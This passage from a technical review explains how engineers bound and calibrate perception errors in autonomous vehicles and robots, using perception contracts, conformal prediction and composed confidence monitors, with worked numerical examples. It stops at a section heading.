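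*Refining Perception Contracts* (2023), which used an earlier version of the method, shows where such shapes come from. The method checks whether the aircraft stays inside a corridor that narrows towards the runway. Most of the conditions it removed had ambient light below 0.6 or above 1.15. But the network also failed in nearly normal light when the sun was at 0.25 to 0.4 radians (14° to 23°), because glare made the runway too bright. At the same sun angles, ambient light between 0.4 and 0.6 was acceptable because the sun made up for the dimness. A rule such as "land only when the light is above 0.6" would be wrong in both cases.

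All 30 simulated landings under the accepted conditions stayed in the corridor, while 8 of 10 under the removed conditions left it. From another set of starting positions, the algorithm identified combinations of position and light in which all 30 landings failed. In a second experiment, a simulated drone flying through a series of gates succeeded in all 20 flights under accepted conditions and failed in 19 of 20 under the others. The method clearly separates good conditions from bad ones, but the evidence that landing under good conditions is safe is much weaker, because 30 straight successes are compatible with a failure rate of almost 10%.

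The stability proof requires every estimate to lie in M(x), but the algorithm only aims for a chosen share. In the 2023 landing experiment, the target was 90%, with at most a 0.1% chance of falling short. The number of samples for a tolerance of one percentage point follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far a sample average can stray from the true one:

n = ln(1/0.001) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 34,500

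Strictly, the inequality applies to a contract chosen before sampling, but the algorithm fits M(x) to the same samples, so new data are a better test. In the 30 landings, 98.6% of about 30,000 estimates satisfied the contract, and about 14 per landing did not. One aircraft left its predicted region but stayed within the permitted corridor. The controller evidently tolerates occasional bad estimates, but the proof doesn't cover them.

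### A contract the vehicle can use while driving

M(x) is indexed by the true state, which a moving vehicle doesn't know. Engineers can use such a contract during design and on instrumented test tracks, but the vehicle's own software can't check it. The software needs a set indexed by the perceived state, the preimage of the contract:

M⁻¹(y) = all states x for which y lies in M(x)

Suppose a network's estimate of the distance to the car ahead can be anywhere from 10% too short to 20% too long. At a true distance of 40 m, the estimate lies between 36 m and 48 m. While driving, the software has only the estimate. If the estimate is 36 m, the true distance could be anywhere from 30 m to 40 m, so the software has to assume 30 m to brake safely. In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2024) learn this kind of set of possible true values directly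 from data, so that it contains the actual value with high probability.

If every estimate conforms to the contract, the preimage always contains the true state. If only 99% of estimates conform, it does so in 99% of cases overall, but the share can be far lower among cases that produce a particular estimate, as in the traffic-jam example.

Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, use the preimage to correct a car's perception as it drives. The software calculates the set of possible states, and the controller acts as if the riskiest were true. Their safety proof assumes that the set contains the true state and that any action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one. The second assumption is plausible for braking, since braking hard enough for a car 30 m ahead is also enough for one 40 m ahead. It is harder to justify for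 steering. If the set includes positions near both edges of the lane, steering away from the left edge could take the car out of the lane when it is actually near the right edge.

Tests of the correction covered 54 simulated scenarios, which combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. With perfect perception (the true values), the car completed all 54 safely. When two neural networks did the perception, it was safe only in the nine scenarios with clear skies. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe, and these trips took on average 2.8% longer than with perfect perception.

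In the 12 scenarios that still failed, the set did not always contain the true state. Miao and colleagues had learned the sets from about 5,000 pairs of true and estimated values, and the sets contained the true state 91.2% of the time on other data. Nine of the 12 failures involved the same steering controller, and one of the other two controllers had no failures. The harm done by a wrong set therefore also depends on the controller.

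### Emergency braking with pessimistic error rates

A limit in metres doesn't suit a detector that only reports whether there is an obstacle. Its dangerous error is a miss, and a single miss may do no harm if the next image produces a detection. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, therefore calculate the probability of a collision from the detector's success rate at each distance. A rate estimated from test images can be too high by chance, and it can also vary within a group of similar distances. They allow for both:

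1. Divide the distances into bins and count how often the network detects the obstacle in each.
2. Replace each detection rate with a confidence interval. For an overall confidence of 95% with ten bins, each interval needs a confidence of 99.5%.
3. Fit a smooth curve of detection probability against distance, and widen each interval on both sides by the amount the curve changes within that bin.

Suppose the network detects the obstacle in 560 of 1,000 images taken at distances between 30 m and 35 m. The 99.5% confidence interval for the detection probability is about 0.52 to 0.60. If that probability falls from 0.62 to 0.50 across this distance range, widening the interval to account for the change gives about 0.39 to 0.73. A model checker, a program that examines every possible behaviour of a finite model, then finds the lowest and highest collision probabilities that these intervals allow.

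Widening the intervals makes the result less precise. In the example, the interval becomes almost four times as wide, and the pessimism accumulates over many braking decisions. The upper limit on a safe car's collision risk may then be too high for approval. Narrower bins need less widening, but they contain fewer images, so their confidence intervals are wider, and the model takes longer to check. In a test with an artificial detector, 70% of the widening was enough for the result to contain the true value, so the full widening was unnecessary.

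Cleaveland and colleagues also tested a real detection network in a driving simulator. They collected 181,000 images from 500 approaches to a parked car, then ran 500 emergency stops from 20 m/s, starting 50 m from the parked car. The car crashed in 330 of them. Their calculated range contained the measured safety probability for every bin width they tried. Without the widening, the range contained it only for narrow bins, and with simple detection rates it never did.

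The guarantee assumes that the real detection probability varies no more within a bin than the fitted curve does. A sudden drop at one distance, caused by a reflection for example, would violate this assumption. The confidence intervals also assume independent images, but a 5 m bin contains roughly nine images from each approach. If those nine are nearly identical, the intervals should be about three times as wide.

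Persistent misses are a more serious problem, because the model treats successive detections at known distances as independent. Under this assumption, if the detection probability is at least 0.39, the probability of ten misses in a row is at most 0.7%. But if fog completely hides the obstacle on half of all approaches, that probability is at least 50%, even though the average detection rate may still be 0.5.

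### Bounds on images and bounds on estimates

Much research on neural networks concerns a different kind of bound. A network is locally robust around an image if small changes to the pixels barely change its output. In symbols, with r for the largest permitted change to the image and c for the largest resulting change in the estimate:

‖image′ − image‖ ≤ r ⟹ |estimate′ − estimate| ≤ c

Robustness compares two of the network's outputs with each other, not with the truth, so a network that places the car 3 m too far left in every image is perfectly robust. A perception contract instead limits the error in the network's estimate, however much the image changes. Fog alters nearly every pixel, so it can easily exceed r, the limit on image change, but the contract still holds if the estimate stays accurate enough.

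Robustness concerns only a network's inputs and outputs, so a program can prove it for a given network and image, at least if the network is small enough. Mitra and colleagues stress that such programs cannot prove a perception contract, because the contract refers to a true state that is not part of the network's input.

The difference between a robustness proof and a contract matters for adversarial images, which someone has altered to cause an error. A robustness proof rules out harmful alterations smaller than r around the images it covers. It doesn't cover a sticker on the road or a false lane line, which change some pixels completely. A contract applies to any alteration and defines the harmful ones as those that push the estimate outside the permitted set, but it doesn't show that no such image exists. Tests on ordinary images are poor evidence of that, since an attacker looks for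 the rare image that breaks the contract, much as a spoofer chooses satellite signals that the error model doesn't cover.

Engineers can combine the two bounds. Suppose the true distance from the lane centre is 0.50 m, the network's estimate is 0.55 m, and a proof shows that no permitted change to the image moves the estimate by more than 0.10 m. The error is at most 0.15 m for all the changed images. If the contract allows 0.30 m at that position, none of these changes can violate it. Astorga and colleagues suggest such combinations and propose using the contract as a target for programs that search for harmful images.

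### Images that nobody has tested

The main objection to perception contracts is that a network can satisfy one on every test image and violate it on the next. The altimeter proof also assumed its error bound, but an altimeter's physics gives some reason to expect similar errors in similar conditions. A neural network can fail on an image that looks almost identical to one it handled correctly.

Astorga and colleagues accept that nobody can prove the network meets its contract, and they call a learned contract a conjecture. They argue that testing against it still increases confidence, especially at sites with extra sensors that measure the true state. Each such test also covers more than an ordinary test drive, as the three-lane road example shows. I find this convincing as an argument for better testing, because the contract specifies exactly which errors engineers should look for, but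 it is much weaker as an argument that a vehicle is safe.

Each landing in the experiment used about 1,000 estimates. If at most one landing in 1,000 may contain an estimate outside the contract, the rate of such estimates can be no higher than about 1 in a million. Confirming this limit with 95% confidence takes about 3 million independent images without a violation, and the experiment used 40,000 to build the contract. A contract that permits occasional violations would need less evidence. Mitra and colleagues describe a tool, PACTI, that derives such a contract from a required probability of safety for the whole system.

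*Refining Perception Contracts* lists as a limitation that its guarantee requires the same distribution of images in use as in testing. Testing more images does not remove this requirement. The reported landing tests varied only ambient light and the position of the sun. By comparison, *LARD 2.0* (2026), a collection of runway images for testing landing systems, defines its operating conditions by the geometry of the approach, the types of airport and runway, the time of day and the weather.

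Later work tries to deal with this change of conditions. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) first verifies a model of the vision system and then validates the model in the environment where the vehicle will operate. The validation can show that a contract learned in a simulator doesn't fit a real airport, but it has to be repeated when the environment changes. The controller in *ATOM-CBF* (Yun and Azizan, 2026) estimates the extra uncertainty from images unlike its training data and adapts its actions while driving. This helps with conditions that no one sampled in advance, as long as the software detects that an image is unfamiliar.

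## Calibrating error bounds from recorded data

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that derives an error bound from recorded errors. It needs no model of the noise or knowledge of how the software produced its estimates, so it suits camera networks, whose errors nobody can model. It does assume exchangeability, meaning that swapping a new case with a recorded one would not change their joint probability. Cases drawn independently under the same conditions are exchangeable.

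### From a list of errors to a bound

Suppose a network estimates the distance to the car ahead. The most common version of the method, split conformal prediction, finds ε in five steps:

1. Choose α, the share of new cases in which the error may exceed ε.
2. Collect n cases that played no part in training the network, each with the true distance from a better instrument.
3. Calculate the error of each estimate.
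4. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
5. Take the error at rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as ε. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

With 19 recorded cases and an α of 0.1, the rank is 18, so ε is the second-largest error. A new case brings the total to 20. Because the 20 cases are exchangeable, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20. It exceeds ε only if it has rank 19 or 20, which has a probability of 10%.

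The general proof, which Marques and Berenson also outline, is the same argument with k for the rank in step 5:

- The new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1 among all the errors.
- If its rank is at most k, it is no larger than ε.
- The probability of this is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α because k is at least (n + 1)(1 − α). Ties between errors can only raise it.

The proof does not depend on the network or the shape of the error distribution, so the guarantee holds even for a poor network, though ε will be large. In the near-certainty requirement, α replaces δ, so the software is allowed to believe with confidence 1 − α that the true distance is within ε of the estimate.

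### Sample sizes for near-certainty

With 1,000 cases and an α of 0.05, the rank is 951, so ε is the 50th-largest error. If α is small enough, the rank exceeds n. No recorded error is then large enough, so the algorithm has to return an infinite bound. For an α of 0.0001, a finite bound needs at least 9,999 cases, and with exactly 9,999, ε is the largest recorded error.

The guarantee is also an average over the calibration sets that engineers might have collected. A set that happens to contain too few large errors gives an ε that is too small. With 1,000 cases and an α of 0.05, the bound's actual coverage is between about 93.6% and 96.3% for 95% of calibration sets. This problem is worse for near-certain beliefs. With 9,999 cases and an α of 0.0001, there is a 37% chance that the true failure rate is above 1 in 10,000.

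*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore uses a stricter guarantee, in which the failure rate is at most α with a chosen probability over the calibration data. For α = 0.0001 and a probability of 95%, this takes about 30,000 cases.

The rule of three gives the number of failure-free trials needed to bound a failure rate. If failures are independent and each trial fails with probability p, the probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. An engineer who has seen 3/p trials without a failure can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p.

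Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 10 million, the figure behind WAAS's protection levels, takes about 30 million independent trials without a failure, or about 47 million if one failure occurs. If each trial is a half-hour drive, a fleet of 1,000 cars each driving ten hours a day would need about four years to complete 30 million trials, and the count would start again whenever engineers retrained the network.

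Conformal prediction can't avoid this drawback, because it gives no limit on how far the next error might exceed the largest one on record.

### Why a whole run counts as one case

Suppose engineers record 100 drives of 1,000 frames each. If all 100,000 frames were exchangeable, they would be enough for an α of 0.0001. But the frames of a new drive share the same light, road and weather, so swapping one of them with a frame from an old drive would change the joint probability. Only whole drives are exchangeable, which leaves 100 cases, and the smallest α with a finite bound is then about 0.01.

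A bound for single frames also doesn't determine how likely the error is to stay within ε for a whole drive. If 5% of frames have errors above ε and the errors are independent, only about 1% of 90-frame drives stay within ε throughout. If the bad frames instead make up the whole of 5% of the drives, the other 95% stay within ε.

The usual solution is to score each run by its largest error and apply the algorithm to these scores. With probability at least 1 − α, the resulting ε bounds the error at every recorded moment of a new run, however strongly the errors within a run depend on each other.

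Some researchers instead calibrate each step separately and divide the permitted failure probability, α, among the steps. In *Pixels to Proofs*, Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) do this for robots that a learned model controls from camera images. With an α of 0.05 over 90 steps, each step is allowed a failure probability of 1 in 1,800, so a finite bound requires at least 1,799 cases. They assume that errors in use are exchangeable with the recorded ones, and support this by recording runs with varied starting points and goals. This makes the data more representative, but steps from the same run still resemble each other.

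### Three recent studies

#### Bounds that depend on the vehicle's state

An error bound calibrated from data can replace a perception contract in a proof about the whole vehicle. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, calibrate such bounds, then calculate every state the vehicle can reach if no error exceeds them. Perception errors often depend more on where the vehicle is than on how long it has been moving, so they calibrate a separate bound for each region of the state space. The permitted failure probabilities of all regions add up to 5% per run.

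The simpler test uses Mountain Car, a standard simulation in which a weak car has to gain momentum on one hill to climb another. A network estimates the car's position from blurred images. Of 4,000 simulated runs, 500 were used to choose the regions, 1,500 to set the bounds and 2,000 to test them. With seven regions, the ranges of possible positions over 90 steps had a total width of 4.36, compared with 5.51 for the best result using a separate bound for each time step. The new bounds held throughout 95.2% of the test runs. However, the reachability calculation took 256 hours instead of 48, and with only two regions the total width was above 9.

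The other test is a one-tenth-scale racing car that uses LiDAR to take a corner. The regions barely changed the total area the car could reach (2.46 m² instead of 2.47 m²), but the guaranteed minimum distance from a wall rose from about 20 cm to 21 cm. Coverage was 97.5%, above the 95% target. One likely reason is that adding up the regions' failure probabilities counts a run twice if it fails in two regions.

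Geng and colleagues describe the blur in the Mountain Car test as a change of conditions. The network's training images had no blur, but the calibration runs and test runs both did. The result shows that the method can handle a network operating in conditions it was not trained on, provided that the calibration record includes those conditions.

#### A controller that uses the bound

In *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, Jahanshahi and Chen (2026) use a calibrated error bound to steer a simulated object in a plane among round obstacles with a radius of 2 units. The object can measure its position to within 0.1 on each axis but not its velocity, so software estimates both.

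The calibration uses 500 recorded runs and scores each by its largest estimation error. With an α of 0.05, the error bound ε is the 476th smallest score, 0.0742. The error can grow by at most 0.0003 in the 0.02 seconds between measurements. The controller treats every obstacle as larger by the sum of these two amounts and changes any command that could lead to a collision. If the model of the motion is right, the object avoids the real obstacles throughout any run in which the error bound holds, so the probability of a safe run is at least 95%.

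Jahanshahi and Chen report that safety in simulation exceeded 95%, but they don't say how many runs they tested. The method also requires the complete true state during calibration, which is easy to get in a simulator and much harder on a road.

#### Certificates for a car's clearance

Chang and Ahmed (2026), in *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection*, calibrate predictions of the clearance between a car and other road users, using 300 recorded driving sessions from Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. In each session, a planner proposes 15 paths for the next 4 seconds, and the software selects one and predicts the smallest clearance along it. The score is how far this prediction exceeds the clearance calculated from the other road users' recorded movements.

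They used 150 sessions for calibration and 150 for testing. The software subtracts the calibrated bound, or correction, from each new prediction and certifies the path if the result is not negative. They compared a single forecast of the others' movements with a cautious one, which averages the worst 10% of many sampled forecasts:

| Forecast | Target coverage | Correction | Paths certified | Measured coverage |
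| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single | 90% | 1.43 m | 68.7% | 93.3% |
| Cautious | 90% | 0.03 m | 87.3% | 96.7% |
| Single | 95% | 3.66 m | 40.7% | 96.7% |
| Cautious | 95% | 0.24 m | 84.0% | 97.3% |

Both forecasts meet the target because calibration corrects for any errors in them. The cautious one is more useful because it needs a smaller correction and allows more certificates.

Chang and Ahmed calibrate after the software has selected a path. This matters because selecting paths by predicted clearance favours overly optimistic predictions, just as the margin check in the traffic-jam example selected measurements with large errors. A bound calibrated on all 15 paths would not account for this effect.

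The guarantee still limits only the share of all sessions in which the software certifies a path that turns out to be too close. In the third row, the software certifies only 40.7% of paths, so up to 12% of the certificates could be wrong without breaking the 5% limit, though only one was wrong in the test.

Their theory covers every moment of a session by scoring each session by its worst moment, but the experiment evaluated only one moment per session, so it didn't test this. They also don't claim a guarantee for a car that repeatedly replans its path.

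### Average coverage and coverage by group

Average coverage, like a pooled reliability diagram, can hide large differences between conditions. Suppose one tenth of the cases come from night driving, and the error exceeds ε in half of these and in none of the daytime cases. The overall failure rate is 5%, so the bound meets its guarantee despite failing half the time at night.

In a milder case, Chang and Ahmed calibrated the single forecast separately in each city and got a correction of 0.15 m in Pittsburgh and 2.70 m in Singapore, compared with 1.43 m for all three cities together. With only 50 calibration sessions per city, a few bad predictions can cause much of this difference, so it is weak evidence that the cities differ. In *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*, Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026) state the same limitation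 for their planner, whose guarantee applies to tasks drawn at random, not to each task. With an α of 0.05, a robot that fails in every narrow passage can satisfy such a guarantee if only 5% of tasks involve one.

Ideally, the bound would have the stated coverage for every possible input. Marques and Berenson cite a proof that no method can achieve this with finite data and no further assumptions, unless it returns a region that contains everything. Coverage for a single input is difficult to guarantee because an exact combination of speed, light and distance almost never occurs twice, so the record contains no other errors for that input.

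A practical compromise is to divide the inputs into groups and calibrate each group separately, which guarantees 1 − α coverage on average within every group. Marques and Berenson's program forms the groups from a robot's speed, its command and a camera image of the ground ahead, so a robot that has driven on ice before can get a wider bound on a new icy road. The program chooses the groups using one part of the data and calibrates them on another, because groups chosen to fit the calibration errors would make the bounds too small.

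Each group needs its own minimum number of cases, which is 19 for an α of 0.05 and 9,999 for an α of 0.0001. Three light conditions, four kinds of weather and five speed ranges make 60 groups. At the smaller α, these would need about 600,000 independent cases in total, including many from rare combinations such as snow at night.

Engineers can also fix the rule for near-certainty first and then calibrate only on cases that meet it. The guarantee then matches the conditional reading of the requirement, averaged over near-certain cases. In the traffic-jam example, the car declares "at least 40 m" only when the sensor overshoots by 3.5 m or more, so this calibration would give an ε of at least 3.5 m and expose the problem. If the engineers then change the rule to use the new ε, they have to calibrate again, because different cases will meet it.

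Separate calibration can also show that a detector is not good enough. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, apply conformal risk control, which limits the average of a loss instead of the probability of a large error. Their loss is the share of objects in an image that a camera detector misses. They choose the highest confidence threshold τ that satisfies

n/(n + 1) × average loss at τ + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

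With 100 calibration images and an α of 0.2, the average loss on those images may be at most 0.192. In bad-weather images, a single threshold for all conditions missed 25.1% of objects in fog, while separate thresholds missed between 18.8% and 19.4% in every kind of weather. In another driving dataset, a threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night.

Separate thresholds brought the night figure back within the 20% limit, but with 43 to 117 false alarms per image. A car can't brake for that many false alarms, so the guarantee has little practical value at night with this detector. The car must also select the threshold that applies, and Taylor and colleagues' camera-based weather estimators could not reliably identify fog.

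### Bounds that change during operation

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals*, combine two ways of adapting a bound. One uses two models to predict a low and a high value for each input, then calibrates the interval by moving both limits outwards or inwards by the same amount. The interval can therefore be wider in difficult situations and need not be symmetrical. This method's guarantee still holds only on average over all inputs.

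The other, adaptive conformal prediction, changes α after every prediction:

αₖ₊₁ = αₖ + η(α − eₖ)

Here eₖ is 1 if interval k missed the true value and 0 if it didn't, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With a target α of 0.05 and an η of 0.02, each miss lowers αₖ by 0.019, which widens the next interval, and each success raises αₖ by 0.001. Nineteen successes therefore balance one miss, which corresponds to a miss rate of 5%.

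This balance gives a guarantee that doesn't need exchangeability. Summing the rule over K predictions shows that the miss rate differs from α by (α₁ − αₖ₊₁)/(ηK), where αₖ₊₁ is the value after the last prediction. If αₖ falls to zero or below, the interval becomes infinite and cannot miss, and if αₖ reaches 1, the interval is empty and always misses. αₖ therefore stays between about −0.02 and 1.02. If αₖ starts at 0.05, the miss rate is within 4.9 percentage points of the target after 1,000 predictions and within 0.05 points after 100,000.

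But a long-run average doesn't guarantee that the interval is reliable at a particular moment. When the car drives into fog, its intervals may miss the true value several times in a row before they become wide enough, and later successes on a clear road can bring the average back up. The method also needs the true value soon after each prediction. A car can predict where another car will be in one second and then measure its position, but if the sensor has a constant error, the measurement used to check the prediction has the same error.

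### When new cases differ from the recorded ones

#### Changed conditions

If conditions change, the new error is no longer equally likely to have every rank, and the proof fails at its first step. The loss of coverage has a limit if the change is small. Let d be the total variation distance between the old and new conditions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Coverage is then at least

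1 − α − d

*C-GRPO* (2026) proves a bound of this form for training language models, with a further allowance for sample size. Even a small d matters when beliefs must be nearly certain. Suppose fog rises from 2% to 3% of driving and nothing else changes, so d is 0.01. With an α of 0.0001, the permitted failure rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100. Taylor and colleagues point out that weather also persists for minutes. For a car already in fog, the relevant conditions are all foggy, so d is 0.98 and the formula permits a failure rate of about 98%.

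If engineers know how conditions have changed, they can weight the recorded cases to match the new conditions. Suppose night driving made up 10% of the record but makes up 50% of the new use. Each night case should count five times and each daytime case about 0.56 times. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) describes this weighting as a remedy for a fixed change in the inputs. The weighting assumes that errors at night have not changed. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that such weights are hard to determine for inputs with many dimensions, such as camera images, and that this has limited their use in practice.

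#### Feedback from the controller

A controller can change the conditions under which its errors were recorded. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) describes a robot moving among other agents. Its engineers record prediction errors while the controller uses no safety margin, then calculate a margin from those errors and add it. The robot now moves differently, the other agents react, and the recorded errors no longer represent the new situation. For example, if a car starts leaving larger gaps in traffic, more drivers may cut in front of it.

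*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) treats a bound as valid only for the controller that produced the data. For the next controller, it adds an allowance for how much changing the controller can alter the errors. This preserves the guarantee if engineers can justify the allowance, which requires knowing how the system reacts.

Jahanshahi and Chen instead repeat the calibration until ε stops changing. In their example, the control command cancels out of the estimation error, so ε doesn't depend on the controller. The example therefore doesn't show that repetition would work in traffic, where each new margin could change other drivers' behaviour again.

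#### An attacker

An attacker looks for inputs that produce large errors, so the new case is not exchangeable with ordinary recorded ones. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) cites evidence that standard attacks on neural networks also defeat conformal prediction. The defences assume a limit on how much the attacker can change the input.

One defence enlarges the prediction set. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) explains the usual reasoning, which is that if the ordinary set for the unaltered input contains the true answer, the enlarged set for the altered input must contain it too. The original guarantee therefore holds under every permitted attack. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) also shows how to keep the smaller ordinary sets and calculate how far their coverage can fall under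 an attack of any given size.

Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, calibrated on inputs they had deliberately attacked. Coverage changed steadily with the strength of the calibration attack, and at a suitable strength it stayed near the target for a range of later attacks. The method helps only against attacks similar to those used in calibration.

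### Evidence on neural networks' confidence

Conformal prediction can correct for a network's unreliable confidence, but only on average and under the conditions in the recorded data, so the reliability of that confidence still matters. In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that the neural network classifiers of that time were overconfident. A common remedy from the same period, temperature scaling, divides a network's raw scores by a constant T before converting them into probabilities. Engineers choose T using held-out data, and a T above 1 lowers the confidence.

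*Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) describes current 3D object detectors for driving as still poorly calibrated, especially in unfamiliar conditions such as heavy rain or snow. Temperature scaling helps in the conditions where engineers fitted its temperature T, but fails elsewhere because it applies the same correction to every input.

Their alternative measures how closely the network's internal representation of an object resembles those of correctly detected training objects, and adjusts T accordingly. It calibrated both a camera-based and a LiDAR-based detector better than the standard corrections did, in familiar and unfamiliar conditions. This is good evidence that a network's internal data can be used to detect unfamiliar inputs, but the method offers no guarantee for untested conditions.

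*Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors used in new conditions, explains that they can become underconfident as well as overconfident, and that the error can differ between object classes, sizes and parts of the image. Lowering every confidence by the same rule would make some of these errors worse.

Recalibrating a detector's confidence scores doesn't improve its detections. In one earlier study that Taylor and colleagues review, recalibration reduced the calibration error in artificial fog from 18.5 to 10.0 percentage points, but the detector still located objects less accurately than in clear air. In another, a detector applied to a new set of driving images missed 58% of the objects, while only 13% of its detections were wrong. Even perfect calibration of the detections would not reveal a missed pedestrian, because missed objects have no confidence score.

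Robot planners that use language models have a related problem, because a language model's stated confidence can stay high while its accuracy collapses, as in Ferdous's test. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) uses conformal prediction to calibrate the probabilities from a model that checks a robot's actions, since they may be unreliable.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes KnowNo, a planner that uses conformal prediction to decide when to ask for help. The language model scores each possible action, and the planner keeps every action above a calibrated threshold. The robot acts if only one action remains and asks a person if several do. For example, if someone asks for "the cup" when there are two on the table, and both actions pass the threshold, the robot asks which cup the person means.

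With such a threshold, a poorly calibrated model leads to more questions instead of more mistakes. If the model often gives the correct action a probability of only 0.02, calibration lowers the threshold to about 0.02. Many actions then pass it, and the robot often asks for help. But the guarantee holds only on average and assumes that new tasks are exchangeable with the calibration tasks, so a robot that moves from an office to a hospital may act confidently on instructions it misunderstands.

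A robot's task usually takes several steps, so the whole task has to count as one case, as with driving. *CoFineLLM* (2025) calibrates its planner on complete missions and uses the worst error at any step as the score. Someone has to supply a correct plan for each calibration mission, which makes very small values of α impractical.

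## Combining the confidence of several components

A vehicle usually relies on several components, so an error bound for one of them isn't enough to show that the vehicle is safe. In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) discuss an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline on the ocean floor. A forward sonar detects obstacles, a side sonar locates the pipeline, and a neural network steers. Engineers can prove that such a vehicle is safe, but the proof, like the altimeter proof, rests on assumptions. It no longer applies if a strong current changes how the vehicle responds to commands, or if particles in the water blur the sonar images.

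Repeating the proof during a mission would take too much computation, so the vehicle can instead estimate the probability that all its assumptions still hold. Since the assumptions together guarantee safety, the probability of safety is at least as high. It may be higher, because the vehicle can stay safe even if an assumption is false.

### Three steps from a proof to a confidence

Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, turn this idea into a method:

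1. Prove that the vehicle is safe whenever a stated logical combination of assumptions holds.
2. For each assumption, build a monitor that estimates from recent observations how likely the assumption is to hold, and calibrate it.
3. Combine the monitors' outputs with a rule that fits the logical combination.

In the first step, engineers divide the possible starting states and model parameters into small boxes and attempt a proof for each. The assumption is then that the vehicle is in a box where the proof succeeded.

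The logical combination matters because some assumptions apply only some of the time. If the sonar reports no obstacle, the vehicle relies on it not having missed one. If the sonar reports an obstacle, the vehicle relies on the obstacle being real and its distance being accurate. The formula in the 2021 paper swaps the conditions about missed and false obstacles, contrary to the paper's explanation. A monitor built from that formula would ignore missed obstacles exactly when the sonar reports none.

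The 2022 simulation has no obstacles and needs only two assumptions. The first is that the vehicle's distance from the pipeline and its heading lie in the region covered by the proof. The monitor for this assumption keeps many weighted guesses of the vehicle's state, and its confidence is the share of the weight inside that region. The second is that the last four observations fit the equations for the vehicle's motion and sensors.

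The researchers calibrate each monitor with Platt scaling, which fits two constants, c and d, to recorded outputs and outcomes. With m for the original output,

calibrated confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(c × ln(m/(1 − m)) + d))

With c = −1, the output stays the same if d = 0, but an output of 0.99 falls to 0.973 if d = 1. Engineers can also give overconfidence more weight than underconfidence when they fit the constants.

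### When every assumption must hold

Suppose the two monitors report 0.99 and 0.98, and both figures are correct. If the assumptions are independent, both hold with probability 0.99 × 0.98 = 0.9702. If the engineer doesn't know how the assumptions depend on each other, adding the probabilities of failure still gives a bound. At least one assumption fails with probability at most 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03, so both hold with probability at least 0.97.

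| Case | If independent | Guaranteed under any dependence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 and 0.98, both needed | 0.9702 | 0.97 |
| Ten at 0.99, all needed | about 0.904 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 and 0.98, one is enough | 0.9998 | 0.99 |

When every assumption must hold, treating them as independent barely raises the combined confidence an engineer can guarantee, so there is little reason to do it. The number of assumptions matters much more. To guarantee 0.99 confidence that ten assumptions all hold, an engineer needs 0.999 confidence in each.

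When two assumptions must both hold and they share a cause of failure, assuming independence underestimates the probability that both hold. If murky water breaks both at the same time, the failures overlap, and that probability rises towards 0.98. Independence is too optimistic when the assumptions tend to fail at different times, such as one by day and the other at night. Ruchkin and colleagues instead write that assuming independence is conservative unless the assumptions share a cause of failure.

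Test results combine in the same way. *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned components, combines statistical evidence about each component, assuming that the verification procedures are independent. Engineers can largely ensure this by drawing separate random samples for each test. But if all the tests use one simulator with unrealistic fog, separate samples don't remove the error they share.

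### How wrong the combined confidence can be

Real monitors have calibration errors, and these carry over into the combined figure. Let x be the product of two monitors' outputs, M₁ and M₂, and let e₁ and e₂ be their largest calibration errors. Ruchkin and colleagues assume that the two assumptions are independent once x is known, and that x reveals nothing about either assumption beyond what its own monitor shows. If knowing x also doesn't increase either monitor's variance, the product's expected calibration error is at most

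max(4e₁e₂, √(Var M₁ × Var M₂) + e₁ + e₂ + e₁e₂)

For monitors with largest errors of 0.02 and standard deviations of 0.1, this limit is about 0.05, which is five times the permitted failure rate when δ is 0.01. It applies only to the average error.

Another result limits overconfidence at each value of x. Without the condition on variance, both assumptions hold with probability at least

(x − e₁)(x − e₂)

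For x = 0.9702 and the same errors of 0.02, the guarantee is only 0.903, and even perfectly calibrated monitors would raise it only to 0.941. Adding the failure probabilities gives a stronger bound near certainty. Two numbers with product x have a sum of at least 2√x, so the probability that both assumptions hold is at least 2√x − 1 − e₁ − e₂, which is 0.93 here, or 0.97 with perfect monitors. This bound doesn't require the assumptions to be independent.

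The last step goes from the assumptions to safety. The assumptions guarantee safety, so the combined monitor can't be more overconfident about safety than about the assumptions. It is also well calibrated about safety only if the vehicle seldom stays safe after an assumption fails and the engineers' model includes most of the real vehicle's safe behaviour. Falling short of either condition adds to the expected calibration error.

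### Results from two simulations

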